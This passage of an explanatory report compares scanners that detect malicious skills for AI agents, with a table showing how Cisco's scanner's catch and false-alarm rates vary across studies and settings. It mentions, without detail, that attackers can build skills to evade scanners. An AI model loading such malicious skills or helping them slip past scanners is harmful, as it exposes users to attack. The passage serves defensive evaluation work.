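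*Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes another scanner from October, which looks for honest mistakes as well as attacks. The paper reports that analysts confirmed 53 of the scanner's 59 findings on 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories. The scanner also found two weaknesses that arise only when several skills work together, which a scanner that examines one skill at a time would miss.

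### The same scanner in different tests

The three newer methods can't be ranked from these figures, because results can vary more between tests than between scanners. Cisco's scanner, for example, got very different results across several of the studies.

| Study | How the researchers used Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | With Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
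| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With Qwen3 8B, a small model | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No language model, any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| Guo and colleagues | No language model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | No language model, main instruction file only, serious alerts only | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Some of the variation comes from the test skills and some from the settings. Without a language model, the scanner caught 91% of malicious skills when any alert counted, but 2.5% when only serious alerts counted and it could read just one file. Adding a model didn't always help, and in Truong-Le and colleagues' test, the small model made the scanner worse on both measures.

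To know how a scanner will perform, a marketplace therefore has to test it on a random sample of the marketplace's own skills, with the model and threshold it plans to use. Such a test still measures only how well the scanner detects ordinary attacks, and researchers have shown that attackers can design skills to evade scanners.
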